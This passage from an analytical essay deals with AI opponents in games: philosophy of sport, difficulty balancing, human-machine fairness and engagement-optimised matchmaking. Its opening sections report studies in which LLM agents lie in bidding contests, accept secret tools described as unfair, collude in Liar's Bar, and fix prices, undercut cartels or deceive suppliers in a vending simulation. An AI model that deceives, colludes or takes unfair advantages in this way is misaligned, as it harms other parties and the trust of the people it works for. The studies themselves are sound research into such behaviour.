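The models lied in most sessions under the default instruction, which neither permitted nor suggested lying. Permission to lie led to more false claims, especially in debates, but did not consistently raise win rates.

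This does not show that lying is ineffective, because both bidders in a debate had the same permission to lie and only one could win. In debates between Kimi-K2 and Qwen, for example, permission lowered Kimi-K2's win rate from 80% to 66% and so raised Qwen's from 20% to 34%. Ying and colleagues treat Kimi-K2's result as evidence that restraint works better, but Qwen's would support the opposite conclusion. A fair test would give only one bidder permission to lie. In the contests where each bidder sent one message, both bidders' win rates were so low that the client must usually have rejected both, although its published instruction was to name a winner.

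In a further experiment, the first bidder reviewed its performance and rewrote its strategy once. Averaged over the six models, its win rate rose from 6% to 37% with the default instruction and from 7% to 41% with permission to lie. False claims per session rose much less, from 3.3 to 3.7 and from 3.6 to 3.8 respectively. This small increase in lying does not establish Ying and colleagues' claim that the agents learned to win by lying better, since their bids may have improved in other ways.

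Some agents received advice before rewriting their strategies. In one version, the advice was not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation. With this advice, Gemini won every contest, but Gemini and Kimi-K2 made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without advice. Ying and colleagues call this greater rhetorical intensity, though they define the measure as a count of false claims. The advice may have done little to prevent lying because the agents' original instruction still allowed them to misrepresent themselves. The experiment covered only three models and ten scenarios.

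### Accepting an unfair advantage

Some models will accept help they have been told is unfair. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models one of two tools during a four-player game. One was a private channel for messaging a chosen partner, and the other gave both partners secret strategic hints. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and the model could refuse without penalty.

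The games were Liar's Bar, in which players bluff about the cards they play face down, and a text version of Clean Up, the apple-picking game that Willis and colleagues used. The models had a standing instruction to maximise survival and points.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the tool's description but not what it did. The table gives acceptance rates for six of the models, first for the message channel and then for the hints.

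| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | Ethical concerns stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 3% / 0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 95% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% / 0% | 58% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 49% | 0% / 0% |

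GPT-4.1 often acknowledged that a tool was unfair and accepted it for the strategic benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited fairness when it refused, but it also refused a tool that was available to all players on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted the fair tools, so its refusals better distinguished unfair offers from fair ones. Claude and Qwen both accepted the secret tools when the description left out the unfairness, so a refusal can depend more on how a tool is described than on what it does.

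The instruction to maximise survival and points explains some of the acceptances. Without it, GPT-4.1 took the secret hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, though it still always accepted the message channel. DeepSeek-R1's rates fell to 68% for the channel and 24% for the hints. The eight models that Zeng and Rudzicz ran themselves instead of through a provider's service, including the LLaMA and Qwen models, behaved the same without the instruction.

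It is debatable whether accepting a tool amounted to cheating, because the offer appeared to come from the game's designer and a player might reasonably treat it as part of the rules. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the mention of the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate for the channel fell to 52%, and a small Qwen model's fell from 100% to 0%. Most other models did not change their answers about the channel, so the designer's apparent approval explains only a few of the results.

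Once two partners could message each other, they colluded. In Liar's Bar, 80% of their messages shared information about their cards and 74% contained a promise not to challenge each other. The partners went from challenging 98% of the claims they could to challenging 31%, and their scores rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. These games used only four small models, and players who were more selective about challenges to begin with might gain less.

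### Competing vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation from the AI testing company Andon Labs, has several models run rival vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. It extends a single-player test that, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, covers stock, pricing and negotiations with suppliers.

*Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes part of the Arena instruction. The models were told that they were competing with other agents, under threat of shutdown for the less profitable ones. This objective is relative, whereas the instruction in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial in which Claude ran a real office shop, was to generate profits. If every agent keeps to an agreed high price, all of them may earn more without changing their ranking, but an agent that secretly breaks the agreement can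 move up.

Something similar happened in July 2026, in a round between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This made it the cheapest seller and reduced its profit per bottle by less than 2%.

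TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. A single round cannot show whether undercutting the agreed price helped GPT-5.6 Sol win. The later rounds may also have used a different instruction from the one in the Mythos Preview report.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels in the Arena less often than earlier Claude models and performed worse. The company found no instances of the deception those models had used. Its later post, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, describes a return to deceptive negotiation. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it was the only model to propose price fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The developers had changed much else between these models,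 so the results do not show that honesty made Opus 4.8 perform worse.

The Arena includes much newer models than most of the controlled experiments do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran all their agents on Kimi-K2, and the bidders that Ying and colleagues tested date from 2025. Zeng and Rudzicz did repeat their offers with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. These models also refused a tool described as unfair and accepted it under a neutral description, but the experiments on how partners use the tools did not include them.

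### "Win", "win within the rules" and "give me a good game"

None of these studies gave the same model all three instructions in the same game. Their results support some comparisons better than others.

| Instruction | Closest wording tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Win" | Persuade the client to choose you; be among the most profitable agents | Frequent false claims; price fixing by some models |
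| "Win within the rules" | Cooperate and do not deceive; do not lie; a warning about ethical concerns | More defensive programs; mixed effects on lying; most larger models refused unfair tools |
| "Give me a good game" | None | Unknown |

Some evidence suggests that telling a model to "win within the rules" has a different effect from telling it to "win". Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's cooperative instruction changed how agents pursued points. The warning in Zeng and Rudzicz's offers worked on most larger models but less well on several small ones. However, both named the unwelcome conduct, which "within the rules" does not do.

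A general reference to the rules may therefore have less effect. Bluffing is part of Liar's Bar, and a model may assume that a secret channel offered by the game's designer is allowed too. The published part of the Arena instruction does not mention price fixing. Someone who objects to lies, secret alliances or outside help would do better to name them in the instruction, though Ying and colleagues' agents made false claims even when explicitly asked not to lie.

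"Give me a good game" might mean a close result, an opponent of the user's own level, or the strongest opposition available. The cooperative instructions in these studies do not help predict which meaning a model would choose, because they still told it to maximise its own score. To play a close game, a model would also need to judge the user's ability and control its own strength, which none of the studies tested.

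## Whether a helpful opponent should try to win

A person who asks a program for a good game usually hopes to win, but may not want the program to let them win. A program that resigned on the first move would probably not satisfy them, nor would a superhuman engine that beat a beginner in every game. Philosophers have discussed the same problem in games between people, and their arguments suggest four answers: the program could play at full strength out of respect, adopt winning as a temporary aim, adjust its play to entertain or teach, or find out what this particular player wants.

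### Playing at full strength out of respect

The philosopher Robert Simon and two co-authors described sporting competition as a "mutually acceptable quest for excellence through challenge". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020), this view, called mutualism, holds that competitors push each other to improve, so taking part can benefit even the loser, although the result is zero-sum. An opponent who holds back offers less of a challenge, so the other player benefits less. According to a page on competition from Santa Clara University, competitors owe each other their best effort, and each implicitly agrees to give it.

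Full effort also makes the result informative. If the opponent may have been holding back, a player can't tell whether a win reflects good play.

These arguments are strongest when the players are well matched. Under the Elo formula, a program rated 1,600 points above its opponent gives up about one point in 10,000 games. The weaker player learns almost nothing from such games and shows little of their ability in them. The player's consent doesn't help much. In *Competition as Cooperation*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen imagines a skilled martial artist who picks out overconfident novices, gets their consent and humiliates them within the rules. Nguyen thinks the martial artist has still done something nasty.

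Nguyen also argues that mutualism misdescribes play. If the point of basketball were to develop and display excellence, a player with an easy shot should often attempt a harder one. Two players seeking each other's excellence would take turns setting problems just within the other's reach, which is training rather than play. If mutualism is taken literally, then, a program should set its opponent suitable problems, which a superhuman program at full strength seldom does for a beginner.

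Another philosopher, Scott Kretchmar, objects that mutualism underrates winning. In Nguyen's account of the argument, athletes want to win, not only to strive, and talk of cooperation sounds like a loser's excuse. Kretchmar adds that a loser can redeem a defeat in the next match only if winning matters.

The duty to try one's best is also harder to apply to a machine. Between people it is reciprocal, since each player makes an effort and gets a challenge in return. A chess engine gives up nothing by searching another million positions, and a beginner's moves do not help it improve. The remaining reasons for full effort concern the human, who may want a real challenge or a meaningful result.

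### Winning as a temporary aim

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the starting point for much of this literature, Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Someone who only wanted to put a ball through a hoop could use a ladder. Basketball players accept rules that make the task harder because those rules make the game possible. Suits called this acceptance of the rules the lusory attitude.

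*Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of player. An achievement player wants to win for its own sake or for something winning brings, such as money. A striving player takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle, and drops the aim when the game ends.

Nguyen gives the example of playing racquetball with a spouse for health and enjoyment. Suppose the two are evenly matched, and a professional offers free lessons to Nguyen alone. An achievement player should accept, but Nguyen thinks it would be reasonable to refuse, because the lessons would make the games one-sided. During each game, however, Nguyen has to try wholeheartedly to win, or there would be no contest to enjoy.

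People often take up an aim for the sake of something else. Camp, discussing Nguyen's account, gives the examples of knitting or kickboxing for health or company. Striving play is odder because thinking about the wider purpose can spoil the activity. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who was enjoying beating his father at Monopoly so much that he gave his father free cash whenever the game was about to end. The boy wanted the struggle to continue, but the gifts removed much of its point.

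On this view, a helpful opponent should try to win during the game and serve the player through decisions made outside it, such as which game to play, at what strength and with what handicap. People have to put the wider purpose out of mind to do this, but a designer can build the separation into a program. One part chooses the level or handicap before the game, and the search then maximises the chance of winning without access to the reasons for that choice. Leela already works this way in odds games, where it gives up a piece at the start and then plays to win.

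When an agent aims for a close result, the wider purpose affects every move, as it did for the boy. Minibal has an optional rule that makes it play any win it has solved, but this only stops it from giving away the most obvious wins.

On Suits's account, a person who would cheat whenever nobody could notice is not really playing, even if the chance never arises. A chess engine that can output only legal moves would not break the rules, but it does not accept them either. It may therefore seem that a program cannot play a game in Suits's sense, because it has no attitude towards the rules.

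The human may not need the engine to be a player in this sense. Nguyen compares opponents to the glaciers and rock walls that become satisfying obstacles once somebody decides to climb a mountain. A rock wall has no attitude either, but it does not become easier when the climber slips. An engine of fixed strength can be the same kind of obstacle. But a language model that would edit the file storing the position would no longer provide the obstacle that the player chose.

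Separating the game from its purpose works less well for achievement players. Nguyen accepts that when two people both really want to win, their interests still partly conflict. A program need not have an interest in winning, so it could give up the win without losing anything. But an achievement player who values winning because it is difficult would gain nothing from being handed a win, and a striving player would miss out on the struggle.

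### Adjusting to entertain or teach

In 1965 the philosopher James Keating distinguished sport from athletics. According to a summary by the publisher Human Kinetics, sport is a diversion meant to give everyone a pleasant time, while athletics is a contest whose main aim is victory. Sportsmanship in sport protects the shared pleasure, whereas in athletics it only limits what competitors may do to win. A casual game against a program is sport in this sense, so the program should play in whatever way gives the person a good time. A teacher also has reason to adjust how they play, since a pupil learns little from a position in which every move loses.

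The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a further argument from Suits and Kretchmar. People design games to provide engaging problems, and players lose interest when the obstacles are far too hard or far too easy. An opponent is one of those obstacles, so an opponent of the wrong strength makes even a well-designed game fail.

Another philosopher of sport, Randolph Feezell, rejects Keating's division. One person can want both pleasure and victory from the same game, and an opponent that attends only to the pleasure may take away the victory's value. Thomas Hurka's account of games explains why. Nguyen's *Defending Games* describes his view that the main good in games is achievement, and that harder achievements are worth more. A program that makes itself easier to beat therefore makes each win worth less.

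Nguyen replies that difficulty alone does not make a game worth playing. Guidebooks for bouldering, a form of rock climbing, often rate each climb for both difficulty and quality. Some easy climbs have four stars for quality and some hard ones have none, and many climbers travel to find the climbs with stars. John Tasioulas similarly objected to Hurka that counting every blade of grass on a lawn would be a considerable achievement but a miserable game.

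Most methods for balanced and level-matched play change how hard the opponent is to beat. If Nguyen is right, a designer should also consider whether the opponent creates interesting positions. An engine that plays sound moves and then gives away a rook may have the right average strength but still be dull to play against.

### What experiments show about difficulty and enjoyment

The case for adjusting an opponent's strength depends partly on the factual claim that people enjoy a game more when its difficulty matches their skill. Many designers of games and teaching software rely on this claim, which psychologists associate with flow, a state of absorption in a task.

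Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, tested the claim on 311 people. They built a board game in which two players move pieces across tiles carrying one to three coins. A tile turns to lava when a piece leaves it, and the player who collects more coins wins. The computer opponent used Monte Carlo tree search, but its reward was highest when the simulated game ended near a chosen margin. The target was a 15-point win for the human in one group, a draw in another, and a 15-point loss in the third. Everyone played two games, answered a seven-question survey on enjoyment, and then chose whether to play again without further pay.

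| | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 109 | 102 |
| Target margin for the human | +15 | 0 | −15 |
| Median margin | +18 | −1 | −15 |
| Human wins / draws / losses | 100% / 0% / 0% | 13% / 24% / 63% | 6% / 0% / 94% |
| Average enjoyment score (standard deviation) | 39.3 (6.9) | 38.2 (8.0) | 37.5 (9.2) |
| Chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

The opponent controlled the margins well, but neither enjoyment nor the choice to play again differed significantly between the groups. The easy group, who won every game, reported enjoyment just 1.8 points higher than the hard group, who lost almost every game. That gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

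The result for persistence is less decisive. The easy group chose to play again 10 percentage points less often than the hard group, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 22 points, so easy wins may still put people off. In an exploratory analysis, Cutting and colleagues found a small link between winning and playing again, which they interpreted as favouring easier games. But the group that always won played again least, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

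Games in the balanced group were close, but its members lost nearly five times as often as they won. The experiment thus compares large wins, narrow defeats and large defeats, and does not test an opponent that plays close games and wins about half of them.

All three groups also faced an adjusted opponent. No group played against a program of fixed strength, so the study cannot show whether adjustment helps. Cutting and colleagues suggest that adjustment of any kind may have kept enjoyment high, but they also note that the game was new to the participants and lasted only about seven minutes on average. Many participants took part for pay, so they may have responded differently from people who had chosen to play.

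The null result makes the fighting-game study that Oliveira cited harder to rely on, because that study compared win rates much closer together than the ones that made no clear difference here.

Earlier research, as Cutting and colleagues summarise it, points in several directions.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Online chess, with balance measured by the pieces each side had left | Most enjoyment when the sides were about level |
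| Digital games that an experimenter stopped at particular scores | Most enjoyment when the scores were about level |
| Online maths game | The easier the game, the longer people played |
| Follow-up to the maths game | The same, except that moderate difficulty did best when people had chosen the setting themselves |
| Teaching children to read | No difference in engagement between success rates of 60% and 80% |

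A review of 28 other studies found a small overall relation between motivation and the balance of difficulty and skill (z = 0.24), but all of those studies relied on people's own reports of difficulty and skill. Someone who calls a game "too hard" is also saying they would have liked it easier, so using such reports to test the relation is partly circular.

These results concern enjoyment and willingness to continue, and give almost no evidence about lasting improvement. The board game could not have provided any, because its opponent adapted to whatever the players learned. The median change in margin from the first full game to the last was one point or less in every group. This is a drawback of balanced play for players who want to improve, because they cannot see their progress in the results if they always finish about level. Against a program of fixed strength, they would start to win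 more often as they got better.

### Acting on the player's preferences

The follow-up to the maths game suggests that the best difficulty depends partly on whether people chose it. A program might therefore do better to find out what its opponent wants than to apply one rule to everyone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a framework for this kind of problem, which researchers now call an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant act to maximise the same reward. The human knows what the reward depends on, and the assistant has to infer it from what the human does. Inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In an assistance game, the assistant's actions also affect the outcome, so it can ask a question or try something and watch the reaction.

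An opponent can be an assistant in this sense even though it is trying to win. The chess game then sits inside a larger assistance game. In the chess game the two sides have opposite payoffs, and in the larger one they share the aim of giving the person a worthwhile game. The shared reward might be

V = w₁W + w₂C + w₃L + w₄S.

W is the player's chance of winning, C is how close the game is, L is how much the player learns, and S is the opponent's sincerity, or how fully it tries to win with the strength it has. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1 and describe how much the player cares about each. The player knows the weights, at least roughly, but the program doesn't have them.

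Suppose a strong program could play in four ways, with the following made-up scores.

| How the program plays | Winning | Closeness | Learning | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At full strength | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| At a fixed level near the player's own | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| For a close result, easing off when ahead | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| To lose | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The next table applies three sets of weights. A young child cares most about an exciting game (weights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0). A club player is preparing for a tournament (0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3). A challenger wants to face an opponent that is really trying to win (0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.8).

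| How the program plays | Child | Club player | Challenger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At full strength | 0.08 | 0.50 | **0.84** | 0.47 |
| At a fixed level | 0.61 | **0.69** | 0.61 | **0.64** |
| For a close result | **0.70** | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| To lose | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

For the child, easing off when ahead scores best, but only because sincerity has no weight. If sincerity made up more than about 18% of the total weight, and the other weights shrank in proportion, the fixed level would score higher. Children may start to care about sincerity as they grow older, or when they notice that their opponent is letting them win. A parent may also want the child to learn to lose, and the formula does not specify whose weights the program should use.

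The club player needs opponents like those in the tournament, who will not ease off when ahead. Practice against a program that gives back every advantage could teach the player to expect second chances. A fixed level slightly above the player's own would be a reasonable default, though full strength could be more useful for practising a particular opening or endgame.

A stranger who has said nothing could be any of these three people. If the program considers them equally likely, it should play at a fixed level, which has the highest average score even though only the club player likes it best. If it asked and learned which person it was facing, it could score 0.70, 0.69 or 0.84, for an average of 0.74. That is about 0.11 higher than the fixed level's average, so the program should ask unless the annoyance of being asked outweighs that gain.

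Asking a question also makes the calculation much easier. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning over everything an assistant might believe about a person's goals is too slow during an interaction. It finds exact solutions for problems in which one step removes the assistant's uncertainty, as a truthful answer would here. Without such a shortcut, programs can guarantee less. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for repeated assistance that approach, on average, about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best joint plan chosen in hindsight. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

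Striving play also makes it hard for a program to infer the weights from the game itself. A striving player tries as hard to win as an achievement player does, so their moves may look the same. A program that used data only from Nguyen's racquetball games would infer that Nguyen wanted to win, and might play badly as a result. Nguyen's refusal of free lessons would be better evidence. A program should therefore use data on what people do between games, such as which level they choose, whether they accept a handicap, and whether they come back after a narrow defeat or an easy win.

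The weighted sum also misses part of the original puzzle, because it values a conceded win as much as an earned one. A simple correction is to multiply the chance of winning by the opponent's sincerity, so the formula starts with w₁WS instead of w₁W. For the child, the score for losing on purpose then falls from 0.47 to 0.17. Playing for a close result scores 0.58, only slightly more than the fixed level at 0.55. The corrected formula fits a player who wants to win but not to be given the win. However, it depends more heavily on sincerity, which is harder to measure than a score.

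### A strong partner that leaves little to decide

A program can help a person too much as a teammate, as well as resist too little as an opponent. A thought experiment called the Queen's Dilemma illustrates the first problem. An AI plays White, and a human and a second AI play Black together. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. On other turns the AI partner may move any piece, including the queen. The human has told this partner to put winning above everything else.

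If the human plays much worse than the partner, the human's turns introduce errors. The partner can reduce the damage by placing its pieces so that the queen can reach few squares. The human can still make any legal queen move after a six, but the choice no longer has much effect. In a game of 40 moves, the human would get about seven turns, and the partner could make most of them unimportant without breaking a rule or disobeying the instruction.

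The natural reply is that the instruction was wrong. The human wanted to play as well as to win, so a partner that really served the human would have left some decisions open. Suppose Black wins 60% of games if the partner boxes in the queen and 50% if it leaves the queen free. Suppose also that the human has a meaningful choice on 10% of turns in the first case and 90% in the second. If the human gives a weight a to having a choice and 1 − a to winning, leaving the queen free is better when

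0.5(1 − a) + 0.9a > 0.6(1 − a) + 0.1a,

which holds when a is above one ninth, or about 11%. Even a modest wish to take part should then change how the partner plays.

Boxing in the queen may not be a good way to win, because Black would in effect be playing without its strongest piece. The human could also play badly on purpose until the partner gave way. These objections weaken the example as a prediction about chess, but a more general worry remains. A partner that follows the corrected formula still decides how much freedom the human gets, including how many mistakes it can safely allow. Some people would be satisfied with that, since the partner is giving them what they want. Others would say a choice matters less when someone else has made sure it can do little harm.

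A skill-compatible partner can cause a milder version of the same problem, because the positions its teammate handles well may be ones that require little thought.

How much control people want can also change during a game. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied this with hand-and-brain chess, a form of team chess in which one partner chooses the piece and the other chooses where to move it. They point out that systems offering more than one level of control often overlook changes in users' preferences, and that these preferences can depend on trust, the difficulty of the decision and how much control users feel they have. A single weight on having a choice, set before the game, would miss those changes. A partner that let the human take over or hand back decisions at any point would not need to estimate the weight so precisely.

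## What makes a game against a machine fair

A player who gets the kind of opponent they asked for may still call the game unfair. They could mean that the machine had better means than they did, that they never had a realistic chance of winning, or that someone secretly influenced the result. Fixing one of these problems can cause another.

| Arrangement | Same rules and means | Comparable chance of winning | Nothing concealed |
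|---|---|---|---|
| The engine plays at full strength from the usual position | Yes, on the board | No | Yes |
| The engine starts without several pieces, as both sides agreed | No | Yes, if the handicap is large enough | Yes |
| The engine secretly plays worse whenever it is ahead | Yes, on the board | Yes | No |

### The same rules and means

A chess engine and a beginner have the same pieces, but the engine can examine millions of positions before it moves. Whether that is unfair depends on what the game is supposed to test. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) write in *Leveling the Playing Field* that people commonly call a contest unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Physical strength, for example, should not affect a chess game, but it can fairly decide a weightlifting contest. They list seven ways a person and a machine may differ.

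| Kind of fairness | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Input | The information each side receives, and in what form |
| Output | The available actions, and their speed and precision |
| Experience | Time spent playing this game and similar ones |
| Knowledge | Access to knowledge compiled by others, such as opening books |
| Compute | Computing power, which could mean energy, cost or positions searched |
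| Psychological | Exposure to fear, stress and fatigue |
| Common sense | General knowledge, for example that fire is dangerous |

In contests between people, organisers usually regulate only input and output, for instance through weight classes and bans on certain drugs. They treat other differences as part of a player's skill. People praise a player who calculates further ahead than an opponent, but the same ability may seem unfair in a machine.

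In board games, a machine's input and output matter little to fairness. AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones, and giving it a camera and a robot arm would not have made its matches fairer. Players have complained about knowledge and nerves. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov argued that he should have been able to see the computer's earlier games. Deep Blue's team had prepared openings specifically for him, although none of that preparation came up in the match.

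In video games, designers have restricted how agents see and act. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, beat two professionals behind closed doors while it could see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden by "fog of war" because none of its units could see them. For a later live match, DeepMind made it move a camera as a person does, and it lost to one of the same professionals. One match is too little evidence to show how much the camera mattered. The main criticism of AlphaStar was that it controlled many units at once too efficiently, which a camera does not prevent.

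OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, which is in theory comparable to a person's. But according to Canaan and colleagues, the AI researcher Mike Cook observed that it still interrupted spells and combined its heroes' abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

A delay equalises only part of the time needed to respond. If an enemy's spell takes 400 milliseconds to cast and both sides need 200 to notice it, the agent can then act immediately, but a person who needs another 250 to move the mouse and press a key is 50 milliseconds too late. OpenAI Five also received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, which a person can find only by clicking on each unit. A critic on the news site Motherboard compared this to playing with programmable mice, which have got people disqualified from tournaments.

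Equal rules can also favour the side that helped choose them. Early matches against OpenAI Five used only some of Dota 2's heroes and left out Roshan, a powerful monster that teams often fight over. Both teams played under these restrictions, but players objected that the game was no longer really Dota 2. OpenAI dropped most of the restrictions before the 2018 matches against professionals, which OpenAI Five lost. The choice of heroes was still limited when OpenAI Five beat the world champions in 2019.

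Elon Musk proposed stricter limits in November 2025, when he challenged T1, the world champions at the team game League of Legends, to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. According to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with normal human eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a professional. Nobody had confirmed a date by April 2026.

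T1's best-known player, Faker, discussed the match on television with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的* reports that Lee warned the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker without limits on the AI, because people react with a delay and machines do not. Faker said that a match against an AI that could dodge everything instantly would be meaningless, and that judgement and strategy should decide the match.

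The camera would remove the instant readings that critics objected to in OpenAI Five, but it would not equalise training time, computing power or nerves. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They also point out that giving the person the machine's tools becomes absurd, since the person could end up using the same program to choose every move.

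Their conclusion is about whether winning a game can prove human-level intelligence, but a match can be worthwhile without proving that. If the organisers want to test strategy, as Faker does, they need to limit the machine's speed and precision but not its superior calculation.

### A comparable chance of winning

A beginner rarely has an equal chance of winning, even when both sides have equal means. To even the odds, players can agree on a handicap before the game, a matchmaking system can find them an opponent with a similar rating, or the program can adjust its strength during play.

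The Elo formula helps to size a handicap. Solved for the rating lead D, it becomes

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)),

where E is the expected score. Suppose a program has a 400-point lead over a player, so that it should score 91% in ordinary games. The two agree that it will start without a piece, and it then wins 14 games out of 20, or 70%. A score of 70% corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so the missing piece was worth about 253 points, and an even match would need a larger handicap.

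With only twenty games played, the program's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which would make the piece worth between about 90 and 410 points. The piece's value also depends on the time control, as Leela's results at rook odds suggest.

A handicap openly gives the two sides unequal resources. Both can then play to win, and a weaker player who wins knows that they beat the program when it was a piece down.

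Rating-based matchmaking keeps the rules and pieces equal and changes the opponent instead. If the system pairs only players within 50 points of each other, the favourite's expected score is at most 57%. This works only if the players' ratings are known and enough people are waiting. Some systems use Glicko, which gives each rating a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as someone plays more games and grows while they are away. Programs that play at a chosen human level could serve as opponents when nobody suitable is waiting.

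Methods such as AlphaDDA and Minibal adjust the machine's strength during play. They need neither a rating nor a queue, and they can respond when a player is tired or improving. But as with any opponent that holds back, the result no longer reflects the player's ability. Players can still enjoy the contest if they know this, but otherwise they will draw false conclusions from the score.

### Adjustment that keeps people playing

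A company that can adjust a game's difficulty may aim to keep people playing rather than to produce an even result. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), by Xue and colleagues, describes a system for games with levels. The system models a player's progress as a graph of states, with probabilities of moving from one to another. The player may pass a level, fail and try again, or stop playing. Difficulty affects these probabilities, so the system chooses the difficulties that keep the player playing longest. In several Electronic Arts games, Xue and colleagues observed up to 9% more engagement, with a neutral effect on revenue.

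A made-up example shows what this objective can lead to. Suppose a player who fails a level gives up 10% of the time and otherwise tries again. A player who passes will play 20 more rounds on later levels, unless the level they passed is the last.

| Chance of passing on each try | Average tries at this level | Chance of ever passing | Total rounds, later levels remain | Total rounds, last level |
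|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 99% | 20.9 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 81% | 18.9 | 2.7 |
| 0% | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |

An objective of maximising the number of rounds played favours easy levels before the last one, because they keep the player longest, and most players would probably welcome them. On the last level, the same objective favours making the level impossible to pass. Real players would give up sooner if they noticed, and a designer could rule out such a level. But the number of rounds played does not show whether a player is enjoying the game or stuck.

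*EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to choosing opponents. Its method, Engagement Optimized Matchmaking, minimises churn, the failure of players to return within a set time. The paper begins with data from a popular EA game, where seven-day churn depended on players' last three results.

| Last three results, latest on the right | Did not return |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
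| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

For every possible pair, EOMM uses the players' skill ratings to estimate the chance of each result. It then predicts how likely each player is to leave after each result and adds the two players' risks. An algorithm then divides everyone waiting into the pairs with the lowest total risk.

Suppose Anna has just lost twice and Ben has just won twice. Based on the figures in the table, and ignoring draws, their combined risk of leaving is about 7.6% if Anna wins and 8.8% if Ben wins. The average is 8.2% for an even match and 7.8% for a match Ben has an 80% chance of losing, so EOMM would choose the uneven match. Ben's likely defeat lowers Anna's risk of leaving from 3.9% to 3.1% but raises his own from 4.3% to 4.7%.

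Chen and colleagues also considered the case where a player's risk of leaving depends only on the next result. They found that even matches are then the best choice if a win and a loss together carry more risk than two draws, and the worst choice if they carry less.

Chen and colleagues tested EOMM in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches. In groups of 200 to 500 waiting players, it kept an average of 0.7% more players for the next eight hours than skill-based matching did. In groups of 100, it kept 1.2% fewer, and the average gain over all five group sizes was only about 0.3%. Chen and colleagues calculate that 20 rounds of matchmaking would keep 15% more players, but this assumes that the 0.7% gain repeats in every round.

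The simulation also used the same churn model to pair players and to decide who left, so it could not reveal errors in that model. Players who have lost three times may leave more often for reasons other than losing, such as being new to the game. The result shows that the method can pursue its objective, but not that real players would stay longer.

Chen and colleagues say a company could replace churn with another objective, even spending. That would separate the company's interest from the player's more sharply, though churn already separates them to some extent. At a panel discussion in GamesBeat's *Data-driven versus intuition-driven game design*, a questioner objected that time in a game "can just mean I'm incredibly frustrated". The questioner described paying to get past a level after nine or ten attempts, which earns the company money at first but annoys the player in the long run.

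The two interests can also coincide. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2023) ran a randomised experiment on difficulty in a mobile game. According to Columbia Business School's summary, *easier games more revenue*, players with an easier version bought fewer extras to help them through each round. But they played on one more day and for ten more rounds on average, were more likely to return, and brought in more revenue overall. Still, the experiment measured play and spending, and people can play more without being better off.

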